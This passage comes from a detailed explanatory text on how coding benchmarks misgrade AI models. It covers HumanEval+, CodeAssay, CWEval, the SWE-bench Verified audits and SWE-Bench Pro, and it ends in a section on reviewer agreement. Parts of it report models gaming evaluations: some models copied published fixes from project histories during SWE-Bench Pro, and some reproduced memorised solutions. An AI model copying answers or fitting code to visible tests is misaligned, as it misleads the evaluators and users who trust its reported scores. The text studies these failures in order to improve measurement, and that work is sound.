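| `x // base` becomes `x % base` | "22" | "00" |
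| `x % base` becomes `x // base` | "22" | "113" |

The test with 8 misses all three mutants, mainly because dividing 8 by 3 gives 2 as both the whole-number result and the remainder. The test with 9 catches all three. Together the two tests have a mutation score of 100% on these bugs, but the first solution, which fails on zero, still passes both. Mutants are small changes to the reference, and this reference handles zero without any special code that a mutation could break. A high mutation score doesn't rule out mistakes that arise only in programs written another way. The best source of those mistakes is a collection of wrong answers from people or models.

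### HumanEval with more tests

HumanEval has 164 tasks and originally had about ten tests for each. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) extended it with EvalPlus in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* ChatGPT proposed about 30 difficult inputs per task, and a program generated up to 1,000 more by altering these, for instance by adding one to a number or repeating a list item. For 83 of the tasks, they wrote rules defining valid inputs, so that the tests wouldn't penalise a program over inputs the task wasn't meant to cover. The extended set, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per task.

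Because the reference programs would supply the expected outputs for all these inputs, the team first rewrote every reference and compared it with the original. They found defects in 18 of the originals (11%). Ten had faulty logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of the programs with faulty logic checks whether a date is valid, and contains this condition for months with 30 days:

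```python
if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the function rejects the 31st of every month, including December 31. None of the original tests used such a date, so the bug had not affected any scores. But if the team had generated expected outputs from the old program, correct answers would have failed every test with a valid date on the 31st. Adding inputs to a benchmark with a faulty reference can turn a harmless error into false rejections.

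GPT-4 passed 88.4% of the tasks with the original tests and 76.2% with the extended ones, so its reported error rate rose from 11.6% to 23.8%. About half of GPT-4's wrong programs had passed HumanEval's original tests. The extended tests also put Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, ahead of ChatGPT (67.1% against 63.4%), though it had been slightly behind on the original tests (71.3% against 73.2%).

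Liu and colleagues also looked for a small set of tests that would do nearly as well as the full 764, and their results allow a rough comparison of ways to choose tests. With about 11 tests per task, chosen to run every branch of the reference program, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, barely below its original score. With tests chosen to catch planted bugs, it scored 82.9%. With about 14 tests, chosen to catch other models' wrong programs, it scored 78.7%, close to the 76.2% it scored on the full set. Real wrong answers were the most useful guide for choosing tests, as with the zero in `change_base`.

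EvalPlus's extended version of MBPP also contained broken tasks. In April 2024 the team removed 21 of the set's 399 tasks and expected scores to rise by about four points, according to a copy of its changelog on Ecosyste.ms.

HumanEval+ is no longer much use for comparing leading models. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), five recent models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash, had error rates of 3% to 12% on a sample of 24 HumanEval+ tasks. Kadam thinks the benchmark is likely to be contaminated and that models' scores on it are close to the highest they can reach.

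### What an audit changed in CodeAssay

For *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) wrote their own tasks, and an author who hadn't written them audited each one. The auditor tried to break the reference program, looked for tests of behaviour that the description didn't mention, and wrote wrong programs to see if they would pass. In the first 138 tasks, for which the team kept detailed records, the auditor found at least one defect in 87, although the team had written the tasks with care for this evaluation.

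For 59 tasks, the auditor produced a wrong program that passed the tests. For 28 tasks, the tests required something the description didn't state. Seven reference answers failed or contradicted their own tests, and five contained a security flaw. The team dropped three tasks as unfixable, repaired the others and added 50 more, for a total of 185 tasks.

Replacing the old tests with the audited ones changed the mark for 170 (9%) of 1,890 programs that models had written for 135 of the tasks. Among the changed marks, 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the overall pass rate rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%.

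We can estimate the grader's error rates, *f* and *m*, from these counts. By the audited tests, about 166 of the programs were wrong, and the old tests had accepted 83 of those, so *m* was about 50%. The old tests had also rejected 87 of the roughly 1,724 correct programs, so *f* was about 5%. At those rates, the wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel when the true error rate is about 9%, and the true rate was 8.8%. The average therefore stayed the same by coincidence, not because the old tests were sound.

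The old tests badly understated the gap between models. Among models given the standard prompt, the best and worst were 11.9 points apart on the old tests and 23.7 on the audited ones. The straight-line formula predicts roughly this, since with *f* at 5% and *m* at 50% a true gap of 23.7 points would shrink to about 10.7. The models had worked from the repaired descriptions, so the comparison isolates the change in grading and doesn't show what they would have written from the old descriptions.

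Siddeeq and colleagues split each task's tests into a public half, which the model can see and use to correct its program once, and a hidden half, which determines the score. Without hidden tests, a model can pass by writing code that works only on the examples it has seen. According to the hidden tests, GPT-4o-mini's corrections after a public test failure fixed its programs for four tasks but broke three others that had been right.

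The audited tests still miss bugs. All the tests together run 98.5% of the statements in the reference programs but catch only 82.6% of 4,008 planted bugs. The hidden tests alone catch 74.8%. The true catch rates are somewhat higher, because some planted bugs don't change the program's behavior on any valid input, so no test could catch them.

Seven models passed between 77.3% (GPT-4o-mini) and 98.9% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 tied for first. Each failed only two tasks, both of which the other solved, so this benchmark can't separate them, and a single bad test could put either one ahead.

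### Attacking the program

Ordinary tests use the inputs a cooperative user would supply, so they miss most insecure code. One solution is to attack the program. CWEval, by Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), has 119 tasks in five programming languages. Each has one set of tests for whether the code works and another that tries to exploit a particular weakness. The security tests check the outcome of the attack, such as whether a crafted input makes the program run for too long or whether the code reads memory it shouldn't.

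Peng and colleagues check the tests with two working reference programs per task, one secure and one with a security weakness. The secure program must pass every test, while the insecure one must pass the ordinary tests and fail at least one security test. The insecure program serves the same purpose as a mutant, except that a person chose its bug because programmers are likely to write it.

The older method searches code for known insecure patterns without running it, so it misses insecure code written in an unfamiliar way. On the SecurityEval benchmark, a leading tool, CodeQL, found the targeted weakness in 18% of the programs that GitHub Copilot wrote, while people who read the same programs found it in 74%. These figures appear in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), which ran CWEval on 32 models.

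Among the newest flagship models in each family tested, the share of programs that worked but failed the attack ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote working code 94% of the time, so its error rate would be 6% under ordinary tests and 34% if insecure code also counted as wrong. Its 2024 predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote working code only 69% of the time, but the share of its programs that worked but were insecure was about the same.

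Nearly all the models fail on log injection. A typical program records a message with a line such as `f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"`. This works for normal messages, but an attacker can send one containing a line break followed by text that looks like a separate log entry. Removing line breaks from the message prevents this.

CWEval is older than most of the models in the study, so some of them may have seen its tasks in training and would then look more secure than they are. Its tasks are also single functions. The exploits in BaxBench targeted larger programs, since each of its 392 tasks asks for the whole server side of a web application. When Kadam tested current systems on changes to real repositories, frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks.

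CWEval's attacks enforce security, which its prompts don't mention. In an ordinary benchmark, enforcing an unstated requirement would be a fault. Peng and colleagues defend it by making the danger clear from the task, for example by stating that a web address comes from a user, and the secure reference proves that protection doesn't conflict with anything the prompt asks for. Even so, it's better to publish the two rates separately, so that readers can decide whether an insecure answer counts as wrong when the prompt didn't mention security.

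### Pinning the version

To deal with outdated code, evaluators can choose a software version, name it in the prompt and install it on the test machine. GitChameleon 2.0, the source of the 328 problems above, does this for 26 Python libraries. One prompt specifies version 0.13.0 of seaborn, a library for drawing charts. GPT-4o mini's program used a setting called `bw`, which seaborn had replaced with two others, and it failed the test with a message that named the replacements.

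That test may be too strict. Misra and colleagues call the old setting "deprecated", which normally means it still works but the library's makers advise against it. The failure came from a check written for the benchmark, and the prompt specified a version, not the recommended method. Benchmark makers need to decide whether "outdated" means code that no longer runs or code that programmers should stop writing.

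The leading models in mid-2025, now well out of date, passed 48% to 51% of the problems on the first attempt. The library versions date from 2014 to 2023 and were chosen so that most models would have seen them in training. The problems therefore test whether a model can distinguish between several known versions, not whether it can handle a new release. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the same 316 tasks on machines with older library versions and on machines with newer ones, which exposes programs that work on only one of them.

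Some software updates change a program's results without raising an error. For instance, a newer version of Python adds decimal numbers more accurately, so a program's totals may no longer match those a company has already stored. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 documented changes of this and other kinds in Python, Node.js and the database SQLite. The researchers assembled every possible repair from a menu of code fragments, so they could count exactly how many wrong repairs a given set of tests would accept.

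Tests with typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input, which the authors wrote after reading the release note for the change, reduced this to 6.5%, and the tests still rejected only about 1% of correct repairs. Adding three inputs from GPT-5.6 Luna instead, a cheap model that saw the release note but not the hidden tests, reduced it to 7.0%. So a benchmark maker who wants to detect outdated code should read the release notes and test exactly what changed.

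The extra input worked less well when capable models wrote whole programs. GPT-5.6 Luna made few mistakes, but 71% of its wrong programs that ran without an error passed the typical tests, and 48% still passed when the tests included the input from the release note. The few errors that a strong model makes may be the hardest to catch with a short list of tests, though this evidence comes from a small number of programs.

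### Proofs and answers that don't run

A mathematical proof can cover every valid input, not just the ones somebody chose to test. The benchmark maker writes a *formal specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a proof-checking program verifies that the code meets it. Liu and colleagues call this kind of proof the ideal. The specification then becomes the reference, and it can be wrong too. For `change_base`, a natural specification is that each digit must be smaller than the base and that the digits, multiplied by the right powers of the base and added up, must equal x. An empty string has no digits, so its sum is zero, and the first solution, which wrongly returns an empty string for zero, could be proved correct. The same specification would accept "0022" for 8 in base 3. To exclude both, the specification must also say that the string isn't empty and has no unnecessary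 zeros at the front. People can find such gaps the same way they find gaps in tests, by checking whether the specification rejects programs they know to be wrong.

Tests cannot check explanations or advice, such as why a program is slow or whether a small company should use SQLite or a larger database. Most of the ChatGPT answers that Kabir and colleagues marked wrong had no error in the code. Tests can also miss faults in code. Siddeeq and colleagues included two tasks in which several threads update the same counter, and in standard Python a version without the necessary lock behaves exactly like the safe one.

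Benchmark makers usually leave such questions out. CodeAssay includes a task only if a test can check its behaviour reliably without outside services, and all but one of its tasks avoid third-party libraries. Its 98.9% is therefore a score on self-contained functions, and much of what programmers ask on Stack Overflow is different. A grader can run any code in an answer and test specific claims, such as whether a certain call raises an error, but someone who knows the subject has to read and mark the rest.

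## Checking the tests: the SWE-bench audits

CodeAssay's team wrote its tests to grade models, and an auditor still found faults in most of the tasks. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of changes to real software projects, reuses tests that programmers wrote for their own purposes. Several teams have audited those tests and found that they reject many correct fixes and accept many wrong ones.

### From a GitHub issue to a benchmark task

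On GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, someone who finds a bug in a project or wants a new feature can open an *issue*. A programmer may respond with a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge if they approve of it. *SWE-bench* (2023) starts from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. It keeps those that were merged, resolved an issue, changed the project's test files, and had at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks.

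For each task, an assistant gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It edits the code, and the grader then runs two groups of tests that the assistant hasn't seen. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the edit solves the problem. Tests in the second group passed both before and after, so they check whether the edit broke anything else. The edited code has to pass both groups. The grader doesn't compare the assistant's code with the human fix, called the *gold patch*, so in principle any fix that works should pass.

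Test writers usually wanted to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a setting called `copy` had no effect and asked whether they were missing something. The maintainers decided to phase the setting out, and the test checks that anyone who uses it gets a warning with a particular wording. They chose that wording in the pull request discussion, which the assistant can't see. An assistant would fail if it made the setting work, or if it guessed the maintainers' decision but worded the warning differently.

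### Screening by hand

For the same 2024 project, OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to read 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. Including tasks with other serious problems, the screening removed 68.3%. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, from the remainder.

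GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, solved 33.2% of Verified, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. It would therefore have solved about 8% of the removed tasks, so some of them were possible, which is unsurprising because an objection from one of three reviewers could remove a task. Removing harder tasks may also have raised the score, but OpenAI found that scores rose even among tasks that the developers had rated as equally difficult.

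### The tasks that o3 kept failing

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's 2025 model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

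The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of all the tasks, the tests were too strict and required solutions to match details of how the programmer had written the fix. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the issue never mentioned. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

One task with overly strict tests is pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code and includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user wanted the diagrams to include the types that programmers declare for function arguments. The programmer who added this put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file begins by importing that function. If an assistant gives its function another name, the import fails and so does every test in the file, even if the diagrams are correct.

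The task sympy-18199 has the other fault: its tests check for fixes the issue doesn't mention. SymPy is an algebra library, and its function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder when divided by *p*. The issue reports that the function misses the root 0. The pull request fixed that bug and two other issues with the same function, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the reported bug but failed the tests for the other two.

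The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If nobody can solve those 82 fairly, a perfect assistant would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and an assistant with that score that had failed all the broken tasks would have solved about 97% of the sound ones. The broken-task formula predicts this sort of gap between the two percentages for strong models.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which a strong model kept failing. A test that rejects most correct fixes makes a task look hard, so such tests are probably less common among the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't audit. Those tasks may well have tests that check too little, which an audit of failures tends to miss, as in RTL-BenchMT.

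### Strict tests in the whole benchmark

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each issue with its tests and judge whether every reasonable fix by a competent developer would pass. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both models thought some reasonable fix would fail. They tested the method on 206 tasks whose tests human audits and past results had already marked as too strict or fine. It caught 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the others.

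The two models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. Correcting for their known mistakes on the 206 tasks hardly changes that figure, but those tasks were clear cases, and the models probably err more often on borderline ones. The flags were concentrated among tasks that coding systems failed, as OpenAI's sample would suggest. The models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best systems on the public leaderboard had solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those systems had solved.

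The top 30 systems solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others, so a flag doesn't mean that a task is impossible. In one flagged task, a date field in Django, a Python framework for websites, crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The test expects the repaired code to return the text "0-0-0", which the issue doesn't mention. A fix that returned the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test, though an assistant can still pass by guessing the expected text.

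Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict tests, then used the new versions to regrade 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the reported problem. Of these, 61% passed. If all the patches that passed were correct, each of the top 30 systems would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or roughly 7 to 12 points, and 28 of the 30 would change rank.

Those gains are upper limits, because looser tests also let wrong patches pass. When the researchers had the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed. Most of those patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had covered.

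Overly strict tests seem to be about twice as common without human screening. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used AI agents to check SWE-Gym, a set of tasks for training coding models that was built in the same way as SWE-bench. The agents had to back up any claim that a test was too strict by writing an alternative fix and running the tests on it, which they did for 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%). Models, not people, decided that the alternative fixes were valid, and for 128 of the tasks only one of the two models agreed in the end.

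### Answers the models had already seen

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, use a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly require. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and predicted that the hidden tests would check new behaviour. Django did add `edit_only` in version 4.1, which was in development at the time of the task.

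This is contamination, even if the model did not memorise the benchmark. Anyone who knows a recent version of Django may know about `edit_only`, and a good coding assistant should. But the benchmark tests whether an assistant can solve the problem from the issue and the old code, and here information about Django's later history helped GPT-5.2.

Overly strict tests make remembering the gold patch more valuable. If the tests accept any sound fix, remembering the patch helps only with problems the model couldn't otherwise solve. If they accept only the maintainers' version, a model that remembers it passes while a better programmer who has never seen it fails.

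Contamination also makes the 83.6% ceiling less useful. If the system with the best score of 80.9% solved 31 of the 82 broken tasks, as GPT-5.2 may have done, it solved only about 373 of the 418 sound tasks, or 89%. If it solved none of the broken tasks, it solved about 97% of the sound ones. Its error rate on sound tasks could therefore be anywhere from about 3% to 11%, depending on how many broken tasks it solved by remembering or guessing.

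To see how far contamination had spread, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task in Verified for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected code and the exact line numbers of the change. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model knew, so the results can't be used to estimate how much contamination raised a model's score.

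The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence than it seems. The model quoted a comment word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library, but the gold patch deleted that comment, so it was in the old code that every assistant receives. Quoting it shows that Claude had memorised part of Astropy, but not that it knew the fix.

Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, argues on X that public data doesn't make the benchmark invalid, noting that models scored close to 0% at first. This is good evidence that early models hadn't memorised whole solutions. It is much weaker evidence about models trained since then, while the tasks and their solutions have been public and widely discussed. A model can also benefit without knowing a whole solution, as a name like `edit_only` may be enough. OpenAI had already warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text were likely to be contaminated.

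### Patches that pass but are wrong

Some incorrect patches also pass the tests. The grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can miss damage elsewhere in the project. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of the projects' test files on 877 passing patches by three assistants on Verified. They found that 7.8% of these patches failed, which lowered the assistants' scores by 4.5 points on average.

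They also built PatchDiff, a tool that has a language model write tests that one patch passes and another fails. With it, they found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the gold patch in some situation.

One of these patches was for a bug in SymPy. With automatic simplification turned off, creating an ordinary point raised an error because SymPy wrongly treated its coordinates as imaginary. The gold patch corrects the check for imaginary numbers. The assistant's patch skips the check whenever simplification is off, which removes the reported error but also allows points that really do have imaginary coordinates. The benchmark's tests don't include any imaginary coordinates.

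A patch can behave differently from the gold patch and still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches that differed, and judged 22 wrong and four right. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify what the code should do where the patches differed. If the 77 are typical, about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong, and counting them as correct would have raised the scores by 6.4 points (the paper's abstract gives 6.2). If all the undecided ones were wrong too, the share would be about 31%.

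Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, tested newer and better systems. They added tests for code that the existing ones never reached, and wrote plausible but wrong patches to find mistakes the tests missed, much as in mutation testing. They strengthened the tests for half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 systems. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

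Yu and colleagues call the rejected patches incorrect, but some may differ from the gold patch only on a point the issue left open, like the 51 Wang and colleagues couldn't decide about. New tests written around the gold patch can be too strict, like the old ones.

The corrections by Yu and colleagues and by Aggarwal and Hu move scores in opposite directions. The system at 62.2% would score about 71% if it also gained 45 tasks from looser tests, the median gain that Aggarwal and Hu found. But this sum assumes that the two corrections never concern the same patch, and they treat unstated details differently. A score of 78.8% on Verified is therefore uncertain by many points in both directions. For unclear issues, the project's maintainers may need to say whether they would accept a patch.

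### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes a set of 1,865 longer tasks from 41 projects, of which 731 are public. Scale AI, which made the set to avoid the faults of SWE-bench, says that experts rewrote unclear issues instead of discarding them, and that the public projects use licences that should deter companies from training on their code. On the public tasks, the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

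OpenAI then audited Pro and published the results on July 8, 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task in its project, running tests where necessary, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

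The reviewers found four main kinds of fault:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of the code that the prompt doesn't mention.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests check and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

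The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports an example of the last kind, in which the prompt specified one space but the hidden test required two.

The agents and engineers chose overlapping categories for what was wrong in 74% of cases. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the count leaves out any faults the filter missed.

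### How models pass broken tasks

A model that solved all the sound tasks in Pro and none of the broken ones would score 72.6% by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers'. The best models scored 80.3%, so they must have solved at least 56 tasks that the agents judged broken (about 8 points) and at least 105 that the engineers judged broken (about 14 points). These numbers are higher if the models failed any sound tasks.

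Some of these points come from low-coverage tests, which an incomplete fix can pass. The agents considered low coverage the main problem in about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark), and the engineers in about 69 (9.4%). A model that passed all of those would still have to pass at least 26 other broken tasks by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', to reach 80.3%. On most of these, it would have to meet a requirement that the prompt left out or contradicted.

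A model can sometimes pass an unfair test by guessing well, especially if it has learned the project's conventions. In Aggarwal and Hu's validation, the two judges flagged four Verified tasks because the tests required details like an exact error message or a particular order of items. Human reviewers had thought these tasks fair. Nearly all the top systems passed them, apparently by making the same arbitrary choices as the original programmers.

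Models can also copy the answer. The Decoder reports that in June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped Pro from its coding index because some models had taken solutions from the projects' change histories. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), by Pro's makers, reports that one leading model had copied the published fix on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 would more than account for the extra points, though there is no direct evidence of how much copying contributed to the 80.3%.

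Looking up the fix during the test is a worse problem than the contamination in SWE-bench Verified, since a model can do it without having seen the fix in training. But it's also easier to prevent, because cutting off the internet stops lookups, while a model can still remember answers from training.

### The makers' repairs

The new version by Dan and colleagues is also the makers' response to the critics. They had AI agents check the tasks and hired 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours reviewing and correcting them. The makers repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89, leaving 642.

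| Fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Tests check something the prompt doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| Prompt contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Prompt gives away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the grading software or its set-up | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| **Total** | **391** | **89** |

The makers changed or dropped 66% of the tasks, more than twice the share that OpenAI called broken, but the two figures measure different things. More than half of the repaired tasks needed changes only to the grading set-up, such as running one part of a project's tests instead of all of them, and many of these tasks may have been grading answers correctly most of the time. The first four rows of the table, which total 212 tasks (29%), are closer to what OpenAI counted.

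The engineers fixed the prompts and almost never changed the tests. In one task, a program has to list the applications installed on a Mac. When the program can't read an application's name, the hidden test requires `Sample`, but models that followed the prompt returned `Sample.app`. The new prompt includes an instruction to remove `.app`. A second engineer, who hadn't seen the old prompt or the gold patch, then had to solve each rewritten task from the new prompt and pass the hidden tests.

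Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests instead. This keeps the issue as a user wrote it, but the new tests may accept wrong fixes. Adding to the prompt keeps the tests as demanding, but it can give away the solution. It also changes what the benchmark measures, because real users rarely specify every detail. In the SWE-Gym audit, only 184 of 588 attempts to add a missing requirement passed the checks for leaked solutions and remaining faults.

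Most of the tasks that had looked impossible turned out to be solvable once their prompts were repaired. The makers followed up 27 tasks with repaired prompts. No system had solved 18 of them before the repair, and all the leading systems solved 15 of those 18 afterwards. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the whole new version, all but four tasks, and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%. These scores come from a stricter procedure, which cuts off the internet while the assistant works and grades each patch on a fresh copy of the project.

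The 99.4% may still be too high. Dan and colleagues found low-coverage tests in only 34 of the 731 tasks, whereas Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for half the tasks in Verified. The two benchmarks differ, but nobody seems to have run deliberately wrong patches on the 642 tasks to see how many would pass. The makers also acknowledge that their procedure can't stop a model from reproducing a memorized fix, since the models are newer than the public fixes.

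### Who did the auditing

OpenAI's models compete on the benchmarks it audited, and they had done badly on Pro. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 31 points on Pro in Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. When the index replaced Pro with another benchmark, DeepSWE, Codex rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. OpenAI published its criticism of Pro about three weeks later, in the same week that it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

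Datacurve, which made the DeepSWE benchmark, has its own reason to criticise SWE-bench Pro. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve found wrong pass or fail verdicts in about a third of the Pro attempts it reviewed, and that GPT-5.5 led DeepSWE by sixteen points.

These interests are a reason to check the findings, which others have largely confirmed. Scale AI had an interest in defending Pro, but its own review led it to repair or drop most of the tasks. Aggarwal and Hu, at Purdue University, flagged 35% of Pro's public tasks as too strict, slightly more than OpenAI's engineers judged broken for any reason. Aggarwal and Hu had no set of Pro tasks known to be sound, so they couldn't measure how often their judges flagged sound tasks.

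The evidence is weaker on how much of Verified is broken. OpenAI's 59.4% rests on its own engineers' judgements of tasks chosen because its model had failed them. The 23% from Aggarwal and Hu depends on two language models, one of them OpenAI's. But readers can check the examples themselves, for instance by opening the pylint test file and finding the import of `get_annotation`.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, argues that every published coding leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail should include audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. Readers also need to know the benchmark version and whether the assistant could use the internet. The 80.3% on the original Pro and the 99.4% on its repaired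 version come from different models, tasks and rules, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the models improved.

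## Having experts or a model judge the answers

When tests can't mark an answer, an expert or a language model has to judge it. Both will reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones, so anyone who relies on their judgments needs to know how often each error happens.

### A procedure for expert adjudication

Several reviewers are better than one only if they don't influence each other and don't copy the reference. A six-step procedure protects against both problems.

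1. Choose people who know the language, the library and the version that the question concerns. Someone who still works in pandas 1.3 every day may not know that `append` has gone.

2. Hide which system wrote each answer, and mix in some answers by people. Reviewers will sometimes guess anyway, as Kabir's participants did four times out of five, so ask for their guesses and publish how often they were right.

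3. Have at least two people judge each answer separately, before they talk to each other or see the reference. Each writes down a verdict and the evidence for it. Then show them the reference, let them revise, and keep both verdicts. Look into every revision, because either the reviewer had missed something or the reference has misled them.

4. Let them run the code on a machine with the stated version installed, and give them enough time.

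5. Pass disagreements to a third person, who sees both sets of evidence but not the names behind them. Ask for evidence that others can check, such as an input on which the code fails or a page of the documentation.

6. Allow "cannot tell", as Wang and colleagues did for 51 of the 77 patches they inspected, and report how often reviewers choose it. The final error rate can be a range, with the undecided answers counted first as right and then as wrong.

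The rule for combining verdicts also affects the score. Suppose each of three reviewers wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers, and their mistakes are unrelated. If one objection is enough to fail an answer, they will reject 27% of the correct ones. If two must object, they will reject only 2.8%. OpenAI used the one-objection rule to choose tasks for SWE-bench Verified, which is reasonable when throwing away a good task does little harm, but it would be a poor rule for marking answers. The 2.8% figure depends on the mistakes being unrelated. If all three reviewers work from the same outdated accepted answer, they will all reject the `concat` line, and it will fail under either rule.

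Rechecking only the answers on which a grader and the reference disagree saves time, but it misses answers that both got wrong, and each correction can only make the grader look better. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, which tested AI reviewers on 90 code changes, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) avoided this by rechecking all 90 labels against written rules that they had fixed before rescoring. Eight labels changed from wrong to correct, and three changed from correct to wrong.

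### Measuring agreement

Two people who mark answers at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the share of answers on which they agree, *A*, with the share on which they would agree by chance, *C*:

**kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)**

In an invented example, Ana and Ben each mark the same 100 answers.

| | Ben: right | Ben: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
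| Ana: right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Ana: wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Ana and Ben agree on 85 of the 100 answers, so *A* is 0.85. Ana marks 80% of answers right and Ben 75%. If their marks were unrelated, both would say "right" for 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%, of the answers and "wrong" for 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%. That makes *C* 0.65, and kappa is 0.20/0.35, or 0.57. On the scale that Crupi and colleagues use, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is near-perfect.

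Kappa falls when nearly all the answers are right. Suppose Ana and Ben mark a much better assistant. They both mark 84 answers right, they both mark one wrong, and they disagree on the other 15. They still agree on 85 answers, but they would now agree on 84.4% by chance, so kappa drops to 0.04. We can learn almost nothing from their marks about which answers are wrong, even though they are marking as carefully as before. Researchers should therefore publish the full table of counts beside kappa, especially for strong assistants.

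Clear instructions seem to help judges agree. For a separate experiment on short summaries of code, Crupi and colleagues looked at an older set of ratings in which 226 developers had barely agreed on whether a summary covered the content (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.2). So they recruited nine judges and told them what each score from 1 to 5 meant. Agreement on the same question was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. The judges and the summaries also differed, so the instructions may not account for all of the gain.

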